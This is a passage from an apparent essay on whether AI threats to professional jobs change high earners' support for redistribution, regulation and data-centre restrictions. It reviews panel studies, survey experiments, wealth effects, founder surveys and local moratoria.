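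Losing a job made people 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support more welfare spending, other things equal. A fall in income had a much smaller effect. People who lost their jobs did not change their views on unrelated subjects such as global warming, which makes it less likely that they had moved to the left on everything.

Meanwhile, support for welfare spending was falling in the population as a whole, so the estimated effect is larger than the rise in job losers' own support. Suppose 40% of people support more spending at first, both among those who later lose their jobs and among the rest. If support then rises to 55% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second, the estimated effect is 23 points, which is the 15-point rise plus the 8-point fall.

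Margalit thinks the general fall reflected worries about the budget deficit and future taxes. If AI also strained the public finances, high earners who still felt safe might become more market-liberal, while colleagues harmed by AI became less so.

The change was concentrated among Republicans and Independents. Republicans who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare than Republicans who kept theirs, while Democrats changed little. This could be partly because most Democrats already supported welfare spending, but Margalit found that this did not fully explain the difference. He suggests that Democrats who oppose welfare despite their party's position may be unusually firm in that view.

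This is some of the best evidence that people with market-liberal views can change them after a personal loss. However, Republicans are not the same group as high earners, and most of these people lost their jobs because of a recession, not a new technology. Their views also shifted towards compensation, and the results described here do not show whether they wanted to restrict anything.

The change did not last. As people found new jobs, their support for more welfare spending fell significantly, and this happened more often among people on the right. Margalit concludes that most had responded to an immediate need without changing their general political outlook. He also cites a panel study by Linna Martén that found very similar results in Sweden, although the welfare state there is far larger than America's. Swedish people who had found new work held much the same views as those who had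 never lost a job.

In the American panel, views changed mainly when people lost their jobs, whereas the theory of welfare as insurance predicts a change as soon as a job looks less safe. This casts doubt on predictions that experienced professionals, most of whom still have their jobs, will support state intervention because of what they expect AI to do. People also soon returned to their earlier views, which suggests that losing a job didn't permanently persuade them that they needed insurance.

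AI could change people's views for longer if it destroys the value of a skill and not only a job. An accountant who loses a job in a recession can usually find another when the economy recovers. An accountant whose skills have lost their value may have to accept much lower pay permanently, so the need that prompted the change in views would remain. To test this, researchers would have to follow highly paid people from before the threat appeared, but Busemeyer, Gallego and Jacobs and their colleagues each measured people's views only once.

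### Technology workers and skilled visas

Before AI, programmers faced competition from skilled workers hired from abroad. The American H-1B visa lets employers hire such workers, and many of its holders are Indians who work in technology. A programmer who generally favours free markets might therefore want the government to issue fewer of these visas, which would limit trade in labour.

Earlier research had disagreed about whether competition for jobs makes people oppose immigration. Malhotra, Margalit and Mo (2013) argued in *Economic Explanations for Opposition to Immigration* that researchers had confused the prevalence of a threat, meaning how many people face it, with its conditional impact, meaning how strongly it affects those people.

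A strong effect can be almost invisible in a national survey if few people face the threat. Suppose 3% of workers compete with visa holders, and this raises their opposition to the visas by 15 percentage points. Opposition among all workers rises by only 0.45 points. A survey of 1,000 workers would include about 30 of those affected. The standard error of their average would be about 9 points, so a real difference of 15 points could easily look like chance. With 500 of them, the standard error would be about 2 points.

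To reach threatened workers, the researchers surveyed people in 75 counties with a high share of information technology workers in 2009, according to Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra*. They found that fear of losing work led some people to oppose immigration, and called its influence "real" but "limited". It mattered among people whose jobs were threatened by work visas, but there were too few of them to explain opposition to immigration across the country.

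A study described in Washington Monthly seems to contradict this finding. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Margalit surveyed employees in 12 industries with different levels of exposure to immigration, and their results challenged the idea that people oppose immigrants who could compete for their jobs. Both studies can be right if job competition affects views on immigration in a few occupations, such as programming, and hardly at all in most others.

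The visa study shows that well-paid technology workers can favour a restriction when competitors threaten their work. It doesn't show them changing their minds, because the survey compared people within a single three-week period. Foreign programmers also differ from software in ways that affect opinion. For example, some opponents of the visas may dislike immigration for cultural reasons.

*Are American Workers Economically Threatened by Immigrants?* (2014) predicts that cultural concerns will shape the broad debate about immigration, while interest groups fight over H-1B visas. AI policy could divide similarly. A national poll of 2,000 people might include only one or two radiologists, so it could easily miss strong support among radiologists for a rule on who may read a scan, even though their professional body would lobby for it.

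But fear of AI is much more common than competition from H-1B workers. In the survey by Green and colleagues, nearly a quarter of British workers expected to lose from AI, so an ordinary national sample should be able to show whether that fear strongly affects support for redistribution. Support was similar among people who expected to lose and people who expected to gain, and this result is harder to attribute to having too few affected respondents.

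## What happens when workers are shown what AI can do

People who fear automation often already had different politics. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports that in the United States in 2019, left-wing respondents worried more about rising unemployment and inequality from digital technology than right-wing respondents with similar jobs did. The gap was 0.2 standard deviations for unemployment and 0.5 for inequality. The link surveys find between worry and left-wing views may therefore exist partly because politics affects worry.

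Random assignment deals with this problem. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 workers, picks 1,000 by lottery and shows them a film about AI. The two halves will have about the same number of socialists, pessimists and slow learners, and will also be similar in traits nobody thought to measure. If 46% of the viewers then want a robot tax, compared with 40% of the others, the film probably caused the six-point difference, which is larger than the margin of error of about four points.

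Researchers can randomly assign who sees a film about AI, but not who becomes afraid. The film may also make people think about inequality or admire the technology, so researchers usually ask about fear as well as policy views to see whether the two change together.

### The odds for one's own occupation

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 people in the American labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Among the best-paid tenth of workers, those under 40 put the risk at nearly 50% and older ones at less than 30%. Younger high earners have more years of income to lose, and most have had less time to build up savings.

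Golin and Rauh then randomly chose which respondents received information. Those chosen saw the average risk that people in their occupation had reported in a 2020 survey, next to the figure they had just given for themselves. The average was bad news for respondents who had guessed low, but good news for those who had guessed high. The figures were other workers' guesses, although Golin and Rauh told some respondents that the figures came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. The figures had slightly more influence when attributed to people in similar jobs.

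People wanted a higher income tax and a larger basic income the further the risk they were shown exceeded their own guess. Those shown a risk at least 50 points above their guess preferred an average tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a basic income more than twice as large. Learning that the risk was lower than they had guessed had much less effect.

Few people can have received news that bad, because it required working in an occupation whose members put their own risk at 50% or more. Even workers in food preparation and transport, who were among the most worried, gave an average estimate slightly below that. Professionals in occupations where people were less worried would mostly have seen smaller gaps.

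The 4 points also look small beside the correlation between perceived risk and preferred tax rates. Among respondents who had received no information, those who saw no risk of losing their job wanted an average tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of losing it wanted about 33%, a difference of at least 18 points. But someone who puts their own risk at 10% and then reads that colleagues put it at 75% will not simply adopt the higher figure. If such people raised their own estimate by 22 points, the correlation would predict a tax increase of about 4 points (22% of 18). If they raised it by much more, the correlation exaggerates the effect of fear.

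Bad news also increased support for government-funded retraining. It did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation themselves, but it did make them more likely to say they would join a union. Many seem to have wanted retraining to be available while hoping to keep their jobs, as the theory of specific skills would predict.

### Watching ChatGPT do the job

In *What if you see it?*, Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025) used video instead of a percentage, which is easy to dismiss. They surveyed about 6,000 German, Italian and American workers in 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. Some of them watched ChatGPT do the core task that people in their occupation perform most often.

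Workers who were shown what AI can do became more optimistic, on average, about how it would affect them, but a substantial share felt more threatened. The threatened workers became more supportive of regulating technology and of redistribution, and warmer towards "backlash" parties. The optimists became less supportive of both policies.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives another summary of this experiment that seems to disagree. It reports more support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Both accounts can be right if the second describes the average viewer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the video makes 30% of viewers feel more threatened and 50% more optimistic. If the threatened viewers raise their support for redistribution by 10 points and the optimists lower theirs by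 6, the two shifts cancel out and average support does not change. If the same groups move by +15 and −3 on an automation tax, average support for the tax rises by 3 points.

The difference between viewers who felt threatened and those who felt optimistic is weaker causal evidence than the average effect, because the lottery decided who watched the video but not who found it threatening. Viewers who were already anxious or had doubts about big technology companies may have been more likely to feel threatened, and might have responded differently to any news about AI.

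The workers exposed to language models are often highly educated. Presenting an earlier version of *What if you see it?*, Anelli gave two reasons why they might not behave like factory workers displaced by machines. Earlier victims of automation often didn't know why they had lost their jobs, but educated workers may see the cause and connect it to a policy. They also have a strong incentive to protect their investment in specialised skills.

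Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, offer some support for the first reason. They told one group how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and another how it would affect white-collar, cognitive work, while a third group read about something else. They expected news about jobs to increase support for regulating AI, and news about a person's own kind of job to increase it more. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction.

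If professionals understand AI better than most people do, they may be quick to ask for regulation once they learn that it threatens their work. But Heinrich and Witko could not randomly assign knowledge of technology. People who know a lot about it also differ from others in age, education and interests, and any of these differences might explain why they responded more.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

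*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts but were otherwise close to representative of the population. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult document. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

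Before collecting data, the researchers had registered the standard prediction that using AI makes people fear for their jobs, and that this fear makes them want more protection. But people in the ChatGPT group were no more likely than the control group to expect technology, or someone better at using it, to replace them. They also thought AI was better for themselves and for society, saw it as less of a threat to humanity, and were less likely to want the government to limit its use. Even so, they were more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

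Haslberger and colleagues attribute this to sociotropic concern, meaning concern about what happens to society rather than to oneself. A person who has just watched ChatGPT fix an email may conclude that they will gain from the technology, that less adaptable colleagues will lose through no fault of their own, and that the gains will be large enough to pay for helping those colleagues.

Such concern may be self-interested, since widespread unemployment is unpleasant even for people who still have jobs. Haslberger and colleagues cite research by Rueda and Stegmueller in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions of Europe more supportive of redistribution. A wealthy person whose own income is safe could therefore want better benefits for other people for selfish reasons, which the insurance models don't include.

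The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not register it in advance or vary concern for others on its own. ChatGPT's comments on the two opposing texts might have influenced people's politics in some other way. The sample is another limitation, since people who already had accounts in July 2023 were early adopters and may have felt safely ahead of their colleagues.

The finding that using AI did not increase fear may also be out of date. Hartley and colleagues later found that American workers who used AI for more hours a week thought they were more likely to lose their jobs to it. That was a correlation, so perhaps workers in threatened jobs use AI more. But using an agent that completes a day's work without supervision might frighten workers more than spending half an hour with the ChatGPT of 2023 and learning that it can help with an email.

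### Fear for oneself and concern for society

If worry about society were enough to change people's policy views, reading about robots taking other people's jobs should change them. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested this on 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. All read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. Some participants read versions that gave no reason for the layoffs, and others read that the company would automate part of its production.

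Readers of the automation version became more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation. On average, they were no more supportive than other readers of retraining, financial help for displaced workers, higher taxes on firms or regulation of how firms operate. Ladreit's sample was large enough to detect a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, so any undetected effect was probably small.

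This result is weaker evidence against the sociotropic explanation than it seems, because Ladreit's control group also read about mass layoffs. The experiment measures only what naming automation as the cause adds to the sympathy the layoffs had already aroused. When the article gave no cause, close to three quarters of readers supported retraining and financial help. Readers who were told that machines were replacing the workers were more anxious, but they were also more likely to think the company was justified, which may have offset the anxiety.

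The article also affected views on trade and immigration. Among people who said robots or foreign competition had displaced them in the past, those who read about layoffs with no stated cause were unusually supportive of tariffs and limits on immigration. That difference disappeared among those who read that machines had caused the layoffs. Workers who don't know why they lost a job may support restrictions that don't address the cause.

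Arntz and colleagues tried reassuring people instead. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 Americans and Germans aged 18 to 55 who had or wanted a job. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, while about a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves. The two worries were only weakly related. People's jobs helped predict whether they worried about their own unemployment, but not whether they worried about unemployment in their country.

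One group read evidence that industrial robots had not reduced total employment. This lowered their worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that robots had reduced the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers. This had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to harm some groups more than others.

The reassuring study's effect on policy views depended on what people already believed about technology. Optimists wanted less government intervention after reading it, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their policy views. Yet the pessimists were the ones whose worry about national unemployment had fallen. Worries about inequality and about one's own job had shifted mainly among the less pessimistic, whose policy views also changed.

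By contrast, news about a person's own occupation did change views on tax in Golin and Rauh's experiment. Together, these results suggest that fear about the total number of jobs has a weak influence on policy views. Fear for oneself and a sense that the losses are unfair both seem to matter more. In Jacobs's survey, people who expected AI to damage employment in their own industry also tended to want more redistribution, whether they valued work for its own sake or worked mainly for pay.

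Support for state intervention depends partly on which workers are affected. Fan, Ning and He (2024), in *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, ran a survey experiment about installing robots in China and found more support for government intervention when the workplace was dangerous than when it was ordinary. They attribute this to people wanting the state to help only if the workers seem to deserve protection and the policy does not hold back technology too much. An earlier experiment by Jeffrey, which Golin and Rauh cite, similarly found that stressing the unfairness of automation increased support for redistribution.

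The public may have less sympathy for a wealthy corporate lawyer threatened by AI than for a miner displaced by a robot. High earners who want compensation from other taxpayers may have to rely on their own fear to motivate a campaign, and on arguments about clients' safety to persuade anyone else.

### Benefits or limits on the technology

Four of the experiments measured support both for helping people who lose out and for limiting what firms do. The table gives average effects, except where it names a particular group.

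| What people did or saw | Support for benefits or redistribution | Support for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about technology at work (Spain, 2018) | No change | Rose |
| Read that automation, not an unstated cause, was behind layoffs (US, 2022) | No change | No change |
| Used ChatGPT for office tasks (UK, 2023) | Rose | Fell |
| Watched ChatGPT do their own main task (Germany, Italy and US) | No change overall, but rose among the threatened | Rose |

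Support for limits on technology rose when people had been thinking about technology in their own work or watching it do their own task. Ladreit describes another experiment, by Wu, in which reading about automation increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology but had no average effect on views about trade or immigration. People who are thinking about their own jobs appear to turn more readily to restriction than to redistribution, much as the theory suggested for well-paid workers whose benefits would be capped.

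People's views on social policy and on limiting AI may reveal more about their motives together than separately. Haslberger and colleagues' ChatGPT users wanted more social policy and fewer limits on AI, which makes sense if they expected to gain from the technology and were concerned about those who wouldn't. The threatened viewers in *What if you see it?* wanted more social policy and more limits on AI, which makes sense if they feared for their own jobs. A professional who wanted AI restricted but opposed any increase in benefits would be harder to describe as worried about society.

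However, when Fan and colleagues asked about specific policies, respondents preferred training programmes to unemployment benefits or to restricting robots through a tax or a quota. The question concerned industrial robots in a country whose government promotes them, so the result may be a poor guide to the views of European or American professionals facing AI. Still, a study that covers only benefits and limits may miss the policy people like best.

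### Whether high earners respond differently

Most of these results are averages for all workers, or compare people with different beliefs about technology. An average can't show whether a lawyer earning $300,000 and a clerk earning $40,000 respond to the same video in the same way. Golin and Rauh did compare demographic groups, and found no large differences in how strongly the groups reacted to the information.

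A finding of "no large difference" can also result from a small sample. When a lottery divides people into two groups of n, the standard error of the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is about √(2/n). Suppose a fifth of the 1,041 people in the ChatGPT experiment were high earners. That would put about 104 in each group, for a standard error of √(2/104), or 0.14. For everyone else it would be about 0.07. The standard error of the gap between the two effects is then

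√(0.14² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.155

High earners would have to respond about 0.3 standard deviations more or less than other people before the researchers could rule out chance at the usual level, which is twice the average effect that Arntz and colleagues found on worry about unemployment. With 6,000 people, a gap of about 0.13 would be enough, so an experiment as large as *What if you see it?* could detect a moderate difference by income but would miss a small one.

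Another approach is to follow people who are likely to become high earners. Inglese's *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (2025) uses a British panel survey from 2017 to 2024 to study people who were in education before ChatGPT appeared. It scores 18 fields of study by how exposed their graduates' likely occupations were to AI and by how job vacancies in those occupations had changed. Exposure to AI was not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT, the political views of students in different fields would have changed in similar ways.

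Students in fields more exposed to AI moved slightly towards redistribution after ChatGPT's release. On two of Inglese's three measures, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised support by 0.02 to 0.03 on a five-point scale, though one of these results was only marginally significant. A rise of 0.026 is equivalent to fewer than three students in a hundred moving up by one point while nobody else changed. There was almost no effect on the third measure. Effects on voting were weaker still, with a small gain for the Labour Party on one measure and none for the populist Reform UK.

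Those students were reacting to real events over many months rather than to a video, which makes the result more realistic than most experiments. But they had little income or property to defend, and few could have known in 2023 how AI would affect their field. An established radiologist who has a mortgage and knows what the software can do might react much more strongly.

### From a survey answer to political action

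Researchers usually ask about policy a few minutes after the video or article, when its influence should be greatest. Arntz and colleagues found in a follow-up survey that the reassured group's perceptions of automation had not returned to where they started. The effects of political messages seem to fade faster, since Battiston and colleagues found that their message's effect on policy views had disappeared about two months later. Facts may have a longer-lasting effect than a message that only brings a subject to mind. Workers who use AI every day also see what it can do repeatedly, which an experiment with a single video can't reproduce.

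Even a lasting change of opinion may not lead to action. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news made people more left-wing and more willing to join a union, but less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election. If they behaved as they said, some of the new supporters of higher taxes would not vote. People can also state an intention without acting on it. In the study of political messages, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed.

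Small effects could still matter for a profession, because lobbying depends more on money than on majority support. If a demonstration of AI made an extra 5% of a profession's 100,000 members willing to give $200 each to a campaign for restrictions, their pledges would total $1 million, about as much as Waymo spent on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2026. If those members followed through only as often as the people who promised to sign a petition, the campaign would raise about $70,000.

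## Shares, houses and technology fortunes

Someone with a large share portfolio may gain from the same technology that threatens their job. If companies replace expensive staff with software, profits should rise, and shareholders receive much of the benefit. High earners own more shares and more valuable houses than other people. These assets are the main reason to expect many of them to keep their market-liberal views even if AI lowers their pay.

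### How much wealth makes up for lost pay

Suppose a consultant earns $200,000 a year and AI cuts that by 30%, or $60,000. The consultant also has $1 million in shares, and AI raises their annual return by two percentage points. The extra return is $20,000, a third of the loss, so the consultant is still $40,000 a year worse off.

The consultant breaks even when

portfolio × extra return = pay × fall in pay

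To break even, the portfolio must therefore be 15 times yearly pay (0.30 / 0.02), or $3 million. A colleague with the same job and $5 million in shares would gain $100,000 a year from the shares and lose $60,000 in pay, ending up $40,000 a year better off. The table gives the break-even portfolio as a multiple of yearly pay.

| Fall in pay | 1 extra point of return | 2 extra points | 4 extra points |
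|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 25 |

Saving this much from a salary is hard. Someone who invests a fifth of a constant salary at a 5% annual return has about 6.6 times their annual pay after 20 years and 13 times after 30. Older professionals also have fewer years of pay left to lose, and the higher returns could continue through their retirement. AI might therefore divide a law firm by age, with senior partners gaining and associates in their thirties losing.

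The same ratio affects what people want from the government. If a rule halved AI's effect on both pay and returns, the consultant with $1 million would recover $30,000 of pay and lose $10,000 of investment income. The colleague with $5 million would recover the same $30,000 but lose $50,000, and so would have a reason to oppose the rule.

Two extra points every year is a generous assumption. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, much as taxi medallion prices did, so people who buy shares in AI companies now earn an unusual return only if AI proves more profitable than the market expects. A fund that holds the whole market also owns companies that AI will harm. And if AI replaces one small speciality while the rest of the economy changes little, the specialists lose their pay without getting a higher return. (Capital income also weakens the demand for insurance, as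 in the earlier example of the preferred tax.)

### Six weeks of trading shares

Owning shares may also change people's views for reasons other than the money they make. Margalit and Shayo (2021) tested this in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* with about 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave 1,560 of them, chosen at random, £50 each to invest over six weeks. Some traded real company shares, such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, while others traded assets tied to the results of American baseball teams. Another group traded shares with pretend money, and a control group did not trade.

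The researchers asked about political views in what looked like an unrelated survey. According to their 2017 draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences*, they did this to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

People who traded shares with real money moved to the right on questions about fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' own summary, reports a shift equal to 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. If Labour voters averaged 30 on a 100-point scale and Conservatives 50, the shift would be two to three points. The effect in the baseball and pretend-money groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all the groups that traded, the shift largely persisted a year later.

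£50 is too little to change anyone's economic interests, and people's investment returns made little difference to their views. Margalit and Shayo think trading made the stock market more familiar and made people more confident that ordinary investors could succeed in it. After trading real shares, people were also about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in shares, from a base of roughly 24%.

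Most high earners who own shares have already had this experience, which may help explain why they favour free markets. The experiment doesn't show whether a further gain from AI shares would change their views again. Trading made people less keen on market regulation and taxes, but it had no effect on their support for government spending on unemployment assistance. A professional who owns shares might therefore still want better benefits if their job looked less safe, but be harder to persuade that the government should restrict AI.

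### House prices and support for social spending

More people own homes than own substantial investments. In *The Political Economy of Ownership*, Ansell (2014) argues that a house works as private insurance, because its owner can borrow against it or sell it after losing an income. Owners should therefore want less social insurance when house prices rise and more when they fall.

Ansell first compared what the same Americans thought in 2000 and 2004 about spending on Social Security, the public pension scheme. About 14% of homeowners in places where house prices had risen by 10% wanted less spending than they had wanted four years earlier, compared with about 22% where prices had risen by 50%. These estimates allow for changes in income, party and other characteristics. Rising local prices did not have this effect on renters, so the local economy is less likely to explain the result.

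Ansell used British surveys that followed people between 1991 and 2006, through a housing crash and a long boom. A 50% rise in the value of a person's home over three years lowered support for a government guarantee of work by about five percentage points. People whose homes lost value became more supportive. Rising investment income went with more right-wing economic views in general. But three quarters of the sample received £1,000 or less a year from investments, so house prices probably mattered more to politics as a whole. Investment income may matter more than house prices for the wealthiest professionals.

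Right-wing voters' support for redistribution varied most with housing wealth. In a 2009 survey of 29 countries that Ansell analysed, 32% of right-wing voters who owed more than their home was worth strongly agreed that the government should reduce income differences, compared with 12% of those with a lot of housing wealth. Among left-wing voters, the shares were 42% and 33%. The survey measured views at only one time, but the pattern resembles Margalit's finding that Republicans reacted most strongly to losing a job.

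House prices also seem to influence policy. In 18 countries between 1975 and 2001, social spending fell when right-wing governments held office during housing booms, though the results for unemployment benefits were mixed. Ansell had expected housing to be a weaker substitute for unemployment benefits than for pensions, because people can plan for retirement but may not be able to sell a house quickly after losing a job.

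Housing is also poor insurance against a technology that lowers pay across a whole city. If AI cut the salaries of programmers in San Francisco, fewer people could afford houses there, and prices could fall. If a programmer had a $900,000 house with a $600,000 mortgage, a 20% fall in the house's value would remove $180,000 of their $300,000 stake just when they needed it. On Ansell's evidence, programmers in that position would want more from the state, perhaps even if they had kept their jobs.

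### Founders who favour taxes but not regulation

Founders of technology companies are among the people who gain most from new technology. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed founders and chief executives in February 2017. They contacted 4,245 people, of whom 691 responded, and dropped 88 respondents who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most of the remaining respondents were millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed political donors and the general public.

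Respondents chose which of four statements came closest to their view. Each combined tight or loose regulation of business with a position for or against taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Redistribute but don't regulate | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
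| Regulate but don't redistribute | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

Founders gave similar answers to more specific questions. Most supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year (83%) and universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But most also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers (82%) and labour unions to have less influence (74%). The figures for millionaires are much less certain than the others because the public sample included only about 70 of them.

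Broockman and colleagues conclude that the founders' dislike of regulation reflects a sincere liking for markets as well as self-interest. To test this, they asked a random half of the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and 93% said it was. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays, and 96% said it was, although most Democrats and most Republicans in the general public called it unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, most of whom did not yet have a business to protect, were also notably less keen on regulation than Democratic graduates in general.

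Technology founders' support for taxes is less clearly a sacrifice. A founder's fortune is usually in company shares, and Americans don't owe income tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell. A higher tax rate on incomes above $1 million might therefore cost a founder less than a surgeon whose wealth grew by the same amount. A limit on what the company may sell, however, could reduce the value of all its shares.

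Founders in 2017 thus wanted compensation without restrictions. The Spanish survey showed that many workers who feel threatened by technology tend to prefer restrictions to compensation. If the same is true of lawyers and doctors facing AI, some of the richest people in the country will be more willing to fund benefits than to accept the rules these professionals want.

There seems to be no comparable survey of founders from 2025 or 2026, and the 2017 answers predate ChatGPT and many AI fortunes. Companies' actions since then give only a hint of founders' current views. Several AI companies back the retraining group RAISE US, and Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports that technology companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on training for skilled trades. Both fit the earlier preference for helping workers without restricting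 technology. But the companies need electricians to build their data centres, so the spending is weak evidence of what their founders think about taxes or benefits.

### Homeowners against data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones, which run AI, can use as much electricity as a city. They threaten the property and neighbourhood of nearby homeowners, even those who may have nothing to fear from AI at work.

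In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Opponents most often mentioned water and energy use, followed by quality of life, higher utility bills and pollution, particularly noise. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 38% of Americans thought data centres raised home energy costs. Renters pay these bills too, so opposition this broad can't be only about home values.

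Homeowners have more at stake, however, because noise and high bills can also reduce what buyers will pay. The evidence on prices is mixed. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), Alvarez, Argente and colleagues found that data centres raised a county's house prices and employment and, later, its electricity prices. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found that homes near data centres in Northern Virginia had higher prices. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Is there a data center effect on real estate*, the property website Realtor.com found no measurable difference in prices after large data centres opened.

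The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a national study which found that opening a hyperscale data centre, the kind that large cloud and AI companies run, lowered nearby house prices by 6.8%. The effect faded beyond about 14 kilometres. Other large data centres had little effect on prices.

These findings are compatible if a data centre brings jobs and buyers to a county but makes the closest houses less pleasant to live in. The county average would then not reflect the losses of owners next door. An owner with a $500,000 house and a $400,000 mortgage would lose $34,000 from a 6.8% fall, about a third of their $100,000 equity. Most families can't spread that risk because they own only one house.

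### Local limits on building

Local governments have responded quickly. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. Hunter reports that more than 300 temporary bans were in force across 45 states in early November. They most often last a year.

Voters have been even more decisive, favouring tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres settled in 2026 by 4 November, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Hunter's breakdown shows that 33 of 34 proposed restrictions passed, while all 13 measures to encourage building failed, averaging about a fifth of the vote. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over any project worth more than $450 million on a former car factory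 site. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required companies that receive tax incentives to provide financial guarantees, which is more like insurance for the town than a ban.

Some places acted before receiving any applications to build, including Boise, Idaho, which temporarily banned new "mega data centers" on 10 November.

Councils decide these disputes at public hearings, and Miklian cites research showing that homeowners who have time to attend have a disproportionate influence on land-use decisions. But property owners don't all want the same thing. A data centre benefits someone who can sell a field to the developer, while the family across the road has to live with the noise. In New York's earlier disputes over fracking, residents were more likely to win a local ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases.

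A company can often win over local officials by threatening to take its investment elsewhere, but the threat has little effect on residents who oppose a data centre, because they get everything they asked for if it goes to the next county. A lawyer who fears replacement by AI gains nothing from the move, since the software will work just as well from there. Success against data centres is therefore a poor guide to whether professionals can slow AI itself.

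Most moratoria have had little effect on construction so far. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that local moratoria would probably delay only 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts of data centres planned in the areas they cover, not counting a separate pause in Texas (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation nationwide in 2027. Many moratoria came too late or did not apply to the relevant site or permit.

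The timing of restrictions appears to matter. Miklian matched restrictions to 2,191 projects and found that those adopted within six months of a project's announcement were the most likely to coincide with a halt to construction. By the time later restrictions are adopted, a developer may already have permits. This is a correlation, however, and counties that acted early may already have been harder places to build.

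Homeowners who support these limits may still hold market-liberal views. Americans used zoning to keep unwanted buildings away from their houses long before AI, so those who vote against a data centre may be applying an old preference to a new kind of building. Such votes do show that people who dislike regulation elsewhere may accept it near their own property.

### Why building workers take the other side

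Blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides of the dispute over data centres, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). AI has raised demand for construction workers' skills. Levy reports estimates that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of building unions around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for one electricians' union around Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' union in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

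Building unions have therefore lobbied against limits on data centers, including a proposed statewide moratorium in Maine that the governor vetoed. Some have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a similar split inside the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, where other members expect AI to eventually take their jobs.

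An electrician who spends two years building a data centre can then move to another site, while the people beside it live with the noise for decades. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building unions, thinks residents should bargain instead of refusing, by asking companies for changes to a project or millions of dollars for local schools. Money for schools would be compensation, but it wouldn't make up for a fall in the value of the nearest houses.

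## Whether parties and governments respond

A county council can stop a data centre, but only a national government can tax AI companies nationwide or pay large benefits to the people they displace. If politicians respond mainly to the affluent, a change of mind among lawyers and doctors would affect policy far more than the same change among cashiers.

### Whose opinions policy follows

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known evidence that American policy follows affluent opinion. They took survey questions about 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and estimated support for each one among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, and counted the powerful interest groups for and against it.

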